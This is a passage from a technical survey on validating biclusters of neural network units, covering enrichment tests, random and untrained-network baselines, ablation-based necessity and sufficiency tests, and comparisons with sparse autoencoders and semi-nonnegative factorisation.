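The mouse data of Nicholls and Wallace show how a broad context can hide narrower ones. The full data set had 1,143 samples from up to seven tissues. Each bicluster for a disabled gene should have included samples from more than one tissue, but the algorithms rarely returned any that did. Nicholls and Wallace measured how well the biclusters matched each trait with the F₁ score, which is 1 if a bicluster contains all the samples with that trait and no others. SSLB averaged 0.95 for tissues and 0.09 for disabled genes. Scores for disabled genes ranged from 0.04 for nsNMF to 0.12 for FABIA. A bicluster made up of all the samples from one tissue would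 score about 0.03 for any one gene, so nsNMF found almost nothing beyond the tissues.

They then tried samples from six types of immune cell, which differ from each other much less than liver and lung do. Every algorithm returned several biclusters that included all six types. Three methods each found a bicluster made up mainly of samples from multiple sclerosis patients who had received interferon beta, again across cell types. These biclusters appeared under only one of the two normalisations.

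In text, language and document type may act like tissues. Suppose half the inputs are French and half are English, and two units each average two within-language standard deviations higher on French but are unrelated within each language. Their overall correlation is 0.5. If thousands of units shift like this, they form a large, strong block that dominates the search. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on BERT's activations for sentences from four corpora, and it could easily tell most of the corpora apart.

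A block for French reflects a real response to French, but someone who reads 20 of its inputs and happens to see recipes may wrongly conclude that the units respond to cooking. Most corpora record the source of each text, and software can identify its language, so it's easy to check whether nearly all of a bicluster's rows share a source or a language. The analyst can then subtract each unit's mean within each language, which would remove the correlation of 0.5 completely, or search each language separately. If a bicluster contains recipes in English, French and Japanese, a cooking feature becomes much more plausible. If the recipes are all in French, a cooking feature is still possible, because the network may handle French recipes differently from others.

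### Enrichment and written labels

Biologists usually check a bicluster by looking up its genes. Databases such as Gene Ontology and KEGG list the genes known to take part in each biological process, and a bicluster is "enriched" for a process if it contains more of those genes than chance would explain. Li, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison and evaluation of five biclustering algorithms*, describe the standard test. If K of N genes belong to the process, the probability that a random set of X genes contains at least x of them is

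p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, X − i) / C(N, X), summed over i from x upwards

If 200 of 10,000 genes belong to a biological process, a bicluster of 50 genes will contain one of them by chance, on average. If it contains five, the p-value is about 0.003. A bicluster of 500 genes that contains 50 from the process has the same 10% share, but its p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. Li and colleagues object to ranking algorithms by their best p-values because these depend on bicluster size.

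Padilha and Campello ran this test on biclusters from 27 gene expression data sets. They counted a bicluster as enriched if at least one process had a p-value below 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Over all 17 algorithms, 8,259 of 18,488 biclusters (45%) passed on Gene Ontology. The results for eight of the algorithms were:

| Algorithm | Passed on Gene Ontology | Passed on KEGG |
|---|---|---|
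| Plaid | 146 of 146 (100%) | 72 of 115 (63%) |
| ISA | 38 of 40 (95%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| FABIA | 846 of 1,026 (82%) | 144 of 454 (32%) |
| OPSM | 78 of 114 (68%) | 35 of 79 (44%) |
| DeBi | 421 of 664 (63%) | 50 of 313 (16%) |
| LAS | 101 of 197 (51%) | 54 of 192 (28%) |
| CPB | 418 of 1,332 (31%) | 268 of 1,347 (20%) |
| Cheng and Church | 532 of 2,700 (20%) | 470 of 2,700 (17%) |

These rates are somewhat inflated, because Padilha and Campello ran each algorithm that has a random element 30 times on each data set and kept the run with the highest share of enriched biclusters. The rates also agree poorly with the tests on planted biclusters. OPSM and DeBi failed all five of those tests but have high pass rates on Gene Ontology. CPB recovered the widest range of planted patterns but has a low pass rate, partly because it also returned many small blocks that probably arose by chance. So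 failing the Gene Ontology test can be informative, but passing it is weak evidence that a bicluster has the right rows and columns.

One reason is that a bicluster can pass the test with many wrong genes. If ten of its 50 genes belong to the process in the example above, p is below 10⁻⁷ even if the other 40 are mistakes. The test also doesn't use the samples. Genes that work together everywhere will pass with any set of samples, so enrichment can't show that a pattern is specific to a context. Li and colleagues found that biclusters scored higher than 15 random groups of genes, but ordinary clusters of correlated genes probably would too.

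Circularity can raise the pass rate further. To save computing time, Nicholls and Wallace kept only the 4,444 genes that shared a pathway with a disabled gene, and they warn that this makes enrichment more likely. Broad categories are another problem. In one run, 145 of nsNMF's 200 biclusters were enriched for "Metabolism", compared with 39 of SSLB's 188.

Nicholls and Wallace also tried a stricter test. For each disabled gene, they took the bicluster that best matched the affected mice and checked whether it was enriched for a pathway containing that gene. On the full data set, nsNMF did best, at 48%, although it was the worst at finding the affected mice. Broad pathways probably explain this. If most biclusters are enriched for "Metabolism", any disabled gene involved in metabolism will seem to have a match.

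For networks, the usual counterpart of enrichment is a written label. The analyst shows a language model the inputs with the highest activations and asks what they have in common. Unlike enrichment, the label describes the inputs and ignores the units. The possible descriptions are also unlimited, so there is no fixed number of tests to correct for. Similar texts tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, so a good label may describe only that similarity. In *stefanhex s shortform*, stefanhex reports from an informal look that ordinary clusters of activations also each seem to have a single meaning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that labels for SAE latents can score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one.

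Testing the label on new inputs catches descriptions that fit only the original examples. To check whether the label is informative about the bicluster, the analyst should also give the labeller sets of inputs selected using random groups of units, without revealing which sets came from the bicluster.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with human annotators. They noticed the problem while studying coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer. The top examples from each corpus alone would have suggested a clear meaning, but the meaning differed between corpora. The coordinate responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of song lyrics in the Quora questions, to historical events with dates in one set of Wikipedia sentences, and to people taking out objects such as a walkie-talkie in novels.

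They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen using a coordinate, 82% of those chosen using a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. In another 38% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, only one annotator saw a pattern. The coordinates averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

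The illusion arises partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences for any direction lie at the edge of the cloud of activations, often in one small neighbourhood, so they share a topic. Another corpus occupies a different region, so its top sentences for the same direction come from another neighbourhood and share a different topic. Consistent with this, sets of top sentences in which annotators found a pattern overlapped more with the sentences' nearest neighbours than sets without one. Removing the most distant 1% or even 10% of the Quora questions did not eliminate the illusion, so popular inputs can't fully explain it.

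The result applies to biclustering because choosing ten random units and keeping the inputs with the largest sums is the same as choosing a direction and keeping its top inputs. The inputs in such a block may well share an obvious topic even if its units are unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions with a more stable meaning. For each coordinate, they divided each of four corpora into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, compared with less than one in a million expected by chance if the corpora were independent.

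The study is now more useful as a warning about method than as evidence about neurons. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the layer's output, like those of the residual stream, so it isn't surprising that random directions did equally well. Shabalin and Piotrowski's later results on MLP neurons are more encouraging, at least for strong activations. But meaning can still depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction whose meaning flipped within a conversation, which a second corpus of ordinary text might never have revealed. *Position* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to distinguish patterns in the input data, the model's processing, and researchers' interpretations of either.

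### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" regions because they used a standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar weakness, because they return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with stated uncertainty, and testing it against an explicit alternative account of what the network computes.

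The simplest example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 film reviews. Several principal components of the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at p < 0.05, but these correlations should no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests. In the harder cases, the effect is much larger than chance would produce but no larger than in a random network.

The paper describes training linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of trained networks and of 100 randomised copies. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe on it can probably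 learn which words go with good reviews.

The third experiment used activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors entering the model already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between the trained and random results was about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so the trained layers had a real effect. If the trained model had been compared with guessing instead, the information already in the word vectors would have been attributed to its layers.

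Most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical, which is the paper's reply to those who expect better methods to solve the problem. It also argues that judging an explanation by its usefulness doesn't avoid the problem, because a benchmark without a baseline can produce spurious findings too. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Most bicluster searches are exploratory, so the paper's demand applies to them only once someone claims that a bicluster describes how the network works.

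Others have questioned how widely the argument applies. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results for SAEs on random networks but attributes them partly to the labelling procedure. The strongest contrary evidence comes from *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searched for features in individual coordinates of three language models, then repeated the search on untrained copies. In the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 known features was detectable and none of 200 unsupervised candidates was usable. The untrained Mistral model had 11 detectable features and one candidate, which made no sense. The paper tested only one untrained copy of each model, but its results show that some searches find almost nothing when there is nothing to find. This supports using untrained models as a baseline, since the comparison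 can separate good methods from bad ones.

### Controls for a bicluster

No single control covers all these problems:

| Control | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle whole excerpts, separately for each unit | Dependence between nearby tokens | Coarse contexts |
| Swap activations, keeping row and column totals | Popular units and inputs | Coarse contexts and copied text |
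| Search within one language and document type | Coarse contexts | Copied text and templates |
| Label inputs chosen by random units | Labels that reflect only similar texts | Real groups of units that have no effect on the output |
| Shuffle the words of each text and rerun the network | Patterns that depend only on the current word | Patterns that depend on which words are nearby, in any order |
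| Rotate the activations at random and search again | Patterns that don't depend on these particular units | Coarse contexts that involve only a few units |
| Use an untrained network | Patterns due to the words or the architecture | Patterns learned from copied text |
| Use a second corpus | Patterns specific to one collection of texts | Broad contexts found in both |
| Repeat the search with new random seeds | Unstable results | Any artefact in the data itself |

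An untrained network is a demanding comparison because it already has some structure. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that transformers with random weights strongly favour certain next tokens, and traces this to token representations that become more alike through the layers. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, uses random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. It distinguishes this from a permutation test, which shows what results to expect if the data had no relevant structure.

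A bicluster that also appears in an untrained network isn't evidence that training created the pattern, but the trained network might still use it. For example, a block of inputs that all end in "the" could appear in both networks. The comparison should use the sets of inputs or the search's best scores, since unit 50 in one network has no connection with unit 50 in the other. Randomising only one layer's weights makes the test more specific, because the earlier layers keep their trained weights.

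Most of these controls take little compute beyond repeating the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotating activations or randomising one block requires no retraining, and that 20 random versions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

Repeated runs of a method can agree with each other without being accurate. In the mouse data, runs of SNMF agreed about twice as well as runs of SSLB, but SSLB was more accurate on planted biclusters. MultiCluster has no random element, so its runs agree perfectly, but it recovered planted biclusters less than half as well as SSLB. A bicluster produced by copied text will also turn up in every run. Repeating the search on different documents is a better test of whether a bicluster is real.

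A control can also be too strict to be useful. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) measured cosines between directions in activation space and compared them with cosines for random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance. For a Qwen model, the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.995, and a cosine is at most 1, so hardly any real relationship could have exceeded it. For OLMo-3, the 95th percentile was 0.26. The simulated matrices with real means and covariances described earlier could fail in the same way if a single direction dominates a layer. The planted blocks recommended earlier for checking the algorithm can also check the control, since a control that rejects a strong planted block is too strict.

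## Testing groups of units by intervention

A bicluster can pass every control described so far and still have no effect on the network's output. Suppose units A and B both have an activation of 3 on computer code and 0 on everything else, which makes them a perfect bicluster. Unit A adds its activation times (1, 0) to the residual stream, and unit B adds its activation times (−1, 0). On code, the contributions are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which cancel, so removing both units would change nothing. A group can also lack a visible effect because later layers don't use its output, or because other units perform the same function. The activation matrix can look the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires changing the units and measuring the network's output.

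In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared groups of units found from activity with groups found from effects. They studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The units were channels, each of which applies one pattern detector across the whole image. They used 50,000 images to build one matrix of channel activations and another of each channel's estimated contribution to the score of the predicted class, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each matrix. Both autoencoders fitted well, explaining 84% of the variance in the activations and 85% in the contributions.

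For each class, they then took the group that best tracked it and removed the group's strongest channels. Wiping out recognition of the class took fewer removals with groups found from contributions than with groups found from activations. Removing 2% of the channels made the network much worse at recognising black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. One reason contributions worked better is that they can be negative, while activations in ResNet-50 can't, so a very active channel may count against the predicted class. The comparison favours contributions, because they are computed from the output that the test measures. The test images also came from the set used to find the groups.

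*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent biclustering study, skipped this step. It divided the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and a collection of texts into K matched groups, so that each group of neurons would be highly active on its own group of texts. The algorithm alternates between reassigning neurons and reassigning texts to maximise the average activation inside the matched blocks, multiplied by the harmonic mean of the block sizes. The harmonic mean discourages lopsided solutions. It is 50 for two blocks of 50 cells, but only about 2 for blocks of 99 cells and 1 cell.

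With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier that saw only each group's average activation identified the category of 82% of new texts. The classifier identified 79% with groups from k-means and 75% with groups from spectral co-clustering. So the groups carry information about the kind of text. Yu and colleagues assume that a neuron with a high activation strongly affects how the model processes the text, but they never remove a group in their main experiments to check this.

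### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction survives when the group stays and the other units go. Both tests need a measure of how much a prediction has changed. For a language model, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q of every possible next token t:

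D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of D means that the token's probability has fallen to e^(−D), so 0.2 corresponds to 82%, 0.7 to 50% and 5 to 0.7%.

Shilov and colleagues use three tests of this kind. Let C be a group of neurons, S a set of layers that contain some of them, and p the original prediction. Then

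Necessity = D(p ‖ prediction without the neurons of C in S)

Sufficiency = D(p ‖ prediction without any other MLP neurons in S)

Layer necessity = D(p ‖ prediction without any MLP neurons in S)

A group passes on a prompt if the necessity and layer necessity scores are at least 0.7 and the sufficiency score is at most 0.2. A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the group alone preserves the prediction. Here is an invented case in which the model chooses between two words:

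| What is removed | First word | Second word | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| The group | 20% | 80% | 0.83 |
| All other MLP neurons in the layers | 60% | 40% | 0.09 |
| All MLP neurons in the layers | 10% | 90% | 1.36 |

This group passes all three tests. The layer necessity test guards against trivial sufficiency. If a prediction doesn't depend on a layer's MLP neurons, removing nearly all of them won't harm it, and any group left in place will look sufficient.

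The tests also depend on what replaces the removed activations. If a unit's activation is near 20 on every input, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers always receive, which may do a lot of damage, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues use zero, but they exempt the always-on neurons from removal in the sufficiency and layer necessity tests. Arora and colleagues used averages in the study of verb agreement described earlier. The choice hardly matters for a unit that is silent outside a rare context, because its average is close to zero.

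### What a random group would do

In a 2019 study, Lu and Ester used ablation to test groups of neurons found by biclustering. They built a matrix of neurons by data samples for a single hidden layer of a trained network, and filled it with attribution scores from standard methods such as DeepLIFT, which compares a neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. A biclustering algorithm then split the layer into groups with no neurons in common. They suggest that in a layer of 100 neurons, 20 might serve to predict class A and another 20 to predict class B. The ablation experiment indicated that the groups play a critical role in telling samples apart.

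The ablation is almost guaranteed to do some damage, because the matrix already contains estimates of how much each neuron matters. The result confirms that those estimates are roughly right. It is weaker evidence that the neurons belong together, since removing 20 equally influential neurons from 20 different groups might do as much harm. Because the groups can't overlap, the method also has to assign a neuron that helps predict both classes to only one group.

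In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of several image classifiers using either the weights between neurons or the correlations between their activations. They then compared how much accuracy fell when they removed each group with how much it fell when they removed each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

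With 19 random groups, a single real group can't have a p-value below 1/20, so the analysis pools all the groups in a network. Each group's rank becomes a number p between 0 and 1, which is small if removing the group did more damage than removing most of the random ones. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, and would be about 0.98 for groups that are no different from random. A second measure compares amounts of damage instead of ranks. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing the real group and μ is the average damage from removing the random ones, so 1 means no difference.

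The two measures can disagree when a few groups matter a lot but the typical group matters less than a random one. Suppose three of ten groups do twice the random average damage and outrank all their random counterparts, while the other seven do half the random average and rank sixteenth out of twenty. The Fisher statistic is then 1.29, above 0.98, but the size measure is 0.87, below 1.

Most of the networks showed a similar pattern. The table gives the results for groups based on activation correlations within a single layer. The class gap is the accuracy lost on the worst-affected class minus the accuracy lost on the least-affected class.

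| Network and images | Accuracy loss: Fisher statistic | Accuracy loss: size measure | Class gap: Fisher statistic | Class gap: size measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 1.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.46 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.56 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 1.66 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
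| ResNet18, ImageNet photographs | 1.31 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The clustering found more important groups than chance would produce, but the groups were not specific to a class. On average, removing a random group produced a wider gap between classes than removing one found by clustering. Hod and colleagues found that a single synthetic image could often excite a whole group unusually strongly, so the neurons in a group may share visual features that many classes use. Correlations over all images are a poor way to look for units that work together only on some images, and the study didn't try biclustering.

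Random groups matched for size and layer are still an easy baseline to beat when most neurons are inactive on a given input. Intervening on any six influential neurons will do more damage than intervening on six drawn at random from a layer, whether or not the influential ones work together.

### Neuron community discovery

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on a language model. In the search described earlier, they used ten million prompts to link neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that often rank together in the top five of their layers, then split the resulting graph into groups. They left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence is spread over more neurons, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

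They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts, or about 8.9 million after removing duplicates. They tried a group on a prompt only if at least one member ranked in the top five of its layer on that prompt. The tests cover every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers (55 runs for ten layers), so a group spread over many layers could pass using only some of them.

The six neurons that promote a vowel after "an" are the best-studied case. As reported earlier, nearly all the prompts on which the full group passed ended in "an". That leaves open how often the group matters when a prompt does end in "an", so Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 such prompts without checking whether the group passed on them:

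| What is removed from the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |
| Six random neurons | Close to 0 for most prompts |

Ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in these layers are enough to keep most predictions nearly intact. The random sample matters because a necessity score of at least 0.7 would be guaranteed on prompts selected because the group passed. But the group isn't needed on every prompt. For instance, the model still predicts "example" after "to give you an" without it.

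Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons partly duplicate each other. On 100 prompts where the group passed, Shilov and colleagues removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, then tried all 64 subsets of the six. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, and keeping only the layer-14 neuron was enough to reduce it from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 gave 0.65, and removing the layer-12 neuron as well gave 2.20.

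Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. A search that found only the two from layers 5 and 14 would probably fail too, since 0.65 is below the threshold of 0.7. Other groups are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Coverage and the shuffled baseline

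At least one group passed on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts explained, but they mean that a group accounts for what the MLP neurons in at least one layer contribute to the prediction. Coverage falls when the same group has to account for more layers or when groups have to be smaller:

| Largest group allowed | Layers the group must account for | Prompts covered |
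|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The random baseline reached about 3%. Shilov and colleagues built it by taking the groups that had passed on at least one prompt and shuffling neurons between them within each layer. Each group kept its size and its layers, and each neuron appeared in as many groups as before. They then ran the same tests on the shuffled groups. This baseline is much stricter than drawing neurons at random, because every neuron in it has already proved influential on at least one prompt. It comes from the smaller run, on one million prompts, in which they also compared the attribution scores.

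The 3% baseline is high enough to matter, and it probably has at least two causes. First, some neurons have strong enough effects to pass the tests alone. The critical neuron in the copying group, for example, could make a shuffled group pass if only that neuron's layer is tested. Second, a group that spans many layers has many chances to pass on each prompt. The real groups have the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but a single pass on a single prompt is weak evidence that a group works as a unit.

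Ten real groups also cover more prompts than ten shuffled groups, about 1.5% compared with less than 0.2% at the best resolution.

To see what the groups do, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 groups, with the predictions before and after removing the group, and asked it to choose a category:

| Category | Example | Share of groups | Share of covered prompts |
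|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completes "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Holds down the word "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closes a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promotes football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishes a split word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adds or multiplies numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
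| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Some of the effects are quite specific. The "each other" group promotes "each" only where the phrase fits. Removing two neurons in layer 29 raises the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 21% to 74%, so these neurons suppress the word there. When the model completes the factorisation 799 = 17 × 47, removing a group of 42 neurons changes its answer from 47 to 43.

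Groups that respond to a topic cover few prompts. Topics may still matter in the network, because a topic usually affects many tokens slightly and the scores cover only the next token. The labels come from a language model, and Shilov and colleagues warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

### How strict is the threshold for a link?

Two neurons are linked if they appear together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected by chance. If the counts were normally distributed, an excess this large would occur by chance about six times in 10¹⁶, but the counts are often too small for the normal distribution to apply.

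To illustrate the problem with a simplified calculation, assume that every neuron is equally likely to rank in the top five and that neurons in different layers are unrelated. Each neuron then ranks in the top five on 5/14,336 of the ten million prompts, or about 3,490, and two neurons from different layers appear together 1.2 times on average. If the standard deviation is the square root of that, or 1.1, a pair reaches z = 8 after appearing together 11 times.

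Counts of rare coincidences follow a Poisson distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal. Under the Poisson distribution, the probability of 11 or more joint appearances is 7 × 10⁻⁸. The 30 layers contain 430,080 neurons and about 9 × 10¹⁰ pairs from different layers, so we should expect about 6,400 false links, compared with 0.00006 under the normal distribution.

Even so, the false links would do little harm in this simplified case. They would involve only about one neuron in 34, so they would rarely connect to each other. The Leiden score also subtracts γ for every pair in a group, and γ is at least 32 in the main experiments. A pair joined only by a link of strength 8 would score 8 − 32 = −24, so the algorithm would not group them. A pair would need 37 joint appearances to be worth grouping at γ = 32, which is practically impossible by chance. Any false group that did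 form would then have to pass the causal tests, although the 3% baseline means that these tests can't remove every false group.

Real neurons differ greatly in popularity. Real prompts are also not independent, which is probably the greater problem. If 37 prompts come from the same website template and the same two neurons rank highly on all of them, the link between those neurons is strong enough to form a group. The group might even pass the causal tests on those prompts. It would be a real mechanism, but perhaps one that only continues the template. Shilov and colleagues note that telling broad behaviours from narrow template matching requires a definition of the behaviour and varied prompts to test it on. That was easy for "an", but many behaviours have no clear boundary.

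### How this compares with biclustering

Community discovery returns each group of neurons with the prompts on which it passed, so its output resembles a set of biclusters. But because the method groups the neurons first and attaches the prompts afterwards, the entries on those prompts need not share any pattern. The neuron in layer 14 might produce most of the effect on one prompt, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 might produce most of it on another.

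The advantage of attaching prompts by intervention is that each prompt is in the set because the group changed the prediction there, not because its activations were high. But fixing the neurons first can miss a group whose members act together only in a rare context and act with many other neurons elsewhere. Biclustering is designed to find such groups. Another limitation is that two groups can share a neuron only if they come from different resolutions.

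Shilov and colleagues point out that 10.3% is not an upper limit on how much of the model small groups of neurons could explain, both for these reasons and because the method examines only the final token.

The two approaches could also be combined by running a biclustering algorithm on the attribution matrix, so that a neuron can belong to several groups, and then applying the same causal tests to those groups. Comparing them with the shuffled baseline would show whether allowing overlap produces better groups or only more of them.

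### Coalitions of neurons

Most of these methods group neurons that are active or influential at the same time. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, use ablation to choose the groups in the first place. They score a pair of neurons by how far the effect of removing both differs from the sum of their separate effects:

φ(i, j) = average of (drop without i and j − drop without i − drop without j)

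The drop is how much the network's output score falls. Suppose the score is normally 5. If either neuron can do the job alone, removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the score to 1, so φ = 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. If the job needs both neurons, removing one or both lowers the score to 1, so φ = 4 − 4 − 4 = −4.

Chowdhury and colleagues' formula gives positive scores to neurons that can replace each other, although they describe positive values as cooperation and negative values as redundancy. A method that looks for high values should therefore find groups of redundant neurons, like the "an" neurons, and may split up neurons that each do an essential part of a computation.

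A layer has too many pairs of neurons to remove each pair in turn, so the method estimates the pairs' scores from derivatives. It then divides the layer into groups using an idea from game theory. Each neuron's value for a group is its average score with its three best partners there, and a division is stable if no set of neurons could all get a higher value by regrouping. The algorithm checks sampled sets of 2 to 10 neurons and aims for a division in which at most 10% of such sets violate this condition.

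Chowdhury and colleagues tested the groups on three language models that they had fine-tuned to rate how well a document matches a search query. Removing a group meant restoring its neurons' weights from before the fine-tuning, so the test measures what the fine-tuning added. For the Llama model on new queries, the average loss in ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| How the groups were formed | Loss when one group is removed |
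|---|---|
| Random groups with the same sizes | 0.02 |
| K-means | 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.04 |
| Stable groups, from correlated activations and dissimilar output weights | 0.09 |
| Stable groups, from φ | 0.14 |

Groups clustered by activity did little better than chance, while groups chosen for their joint effect did seven times as much damage as random ones. Part of the difference is expected, because φ selects for joint damage, which is also what the test measures. The random groups also match the stable groups in size but not in how influential their neurons are.

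The scores have two weaknesses for finding context-specific features. They average over all inputs, so a pair with φ = 4 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest gets only 0.04. They are also computed from a score read out immediately after the layer, which leaves out any compensation by later layers. As with Leiden, each neuron ends up in only one group.

### Testing whether an effect depends on context

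For a bicluster, it isn't enough to show that removing the units does damage. The damage should be concentrated on the bicluster's kind of input. One can measure this by removing the units both on new inputs from the context and on other inputs, then doing the same with matched groups, built by swapping in other units from the same layers that are about equally influential in that context. Here are three invented results, given as average divergences:

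| Group removed | Inputs from the context | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bicluster 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Bicluster 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Matched groups | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Disrupting bicluster 1 does damage in its context and hardly anywhere else, and it does more damage than disrupting units that are individually as influential but don't belong together. Disrupting bicluster 2 does as much damage in the context, but that group is important in general, and the search happened to find it there.

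As in the earlier statistical tests, the analyst should choose the inputs from the context by their content. If the effect is weak, it's worth looking for missing units before rejecting the bicluster, for instance by adding the units most strongly linked to it and repeating the test on fresh inputs.

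## Biclustering and sparse autoencoders compared on evidence

No published study appears to have compared a standard biclustering algorithm with an SAE on the same activations. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare SAEs with nonnegative factorisation, principal component analysis, independent component analysis, supervised methods and K-SVD (a classical dictionary-learning algorithm), but not with biclustering. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from one closely related method, from the known strengths and faults of SAEs, and from methods that combine features of both.

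### Semi-nonnegative factorisation of neurons

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation is a close relative of biclustering and also uses the sparse factor model X ≈ Z Lᵀ. The strengths in Z can't be negative, but the weights in L can, which suits neurons with negative activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied the method to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small.

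The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the strengths fixed, it finds the weights by least squares, with a small constant λ for stability:

L = Xᵀ Z (Zᵀ Z + λI)⁻¹

With the weights fixed, it multiplies each strength by a factor that can't be negative, so no strength drops below zero. For a single feature with weights l and current strength z on an input x, that factor is √((l · x) / (z × l · l)) if l · x is positive, and zero if it is negative. In the six-by-four matrix used earlier, the first factor has l = (2, 1, 0, 0) and input 1 is (4, 2, 0, 0), so l · x = 10 and l · l = 5. A starting strength of 8 becomes 4, then 2.8, then 2.4, and approaches the correct value of 2.

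At each training step the algorithm also keeps only the strongest 1% of the weights in each feature for Llama (143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer) and 5% for GPT-2. The strengths have no such cutoff, so inputs belong to a feature to varying degrees. An SAE does the reverse, selecting inputs sharply but giving every unit some weight.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva fitted 100 to 400 features to 200 sentences that a language model wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared the features with three baselines: large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, 100-latent SAEs they trained on the same small data set, and difference in means. Difference in means is a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept.

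In the detection test, a language model described each feature from its top inputs, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that did not. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the feature's average similarity to activations from the sentences that fit, divided by its average similarity to activations from those that did not. Zero means no difference. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 at layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. The features scored about as well as the public SAEs or higher, and they outscored the small SAEs. The paper gives the SAE scores only as plots.

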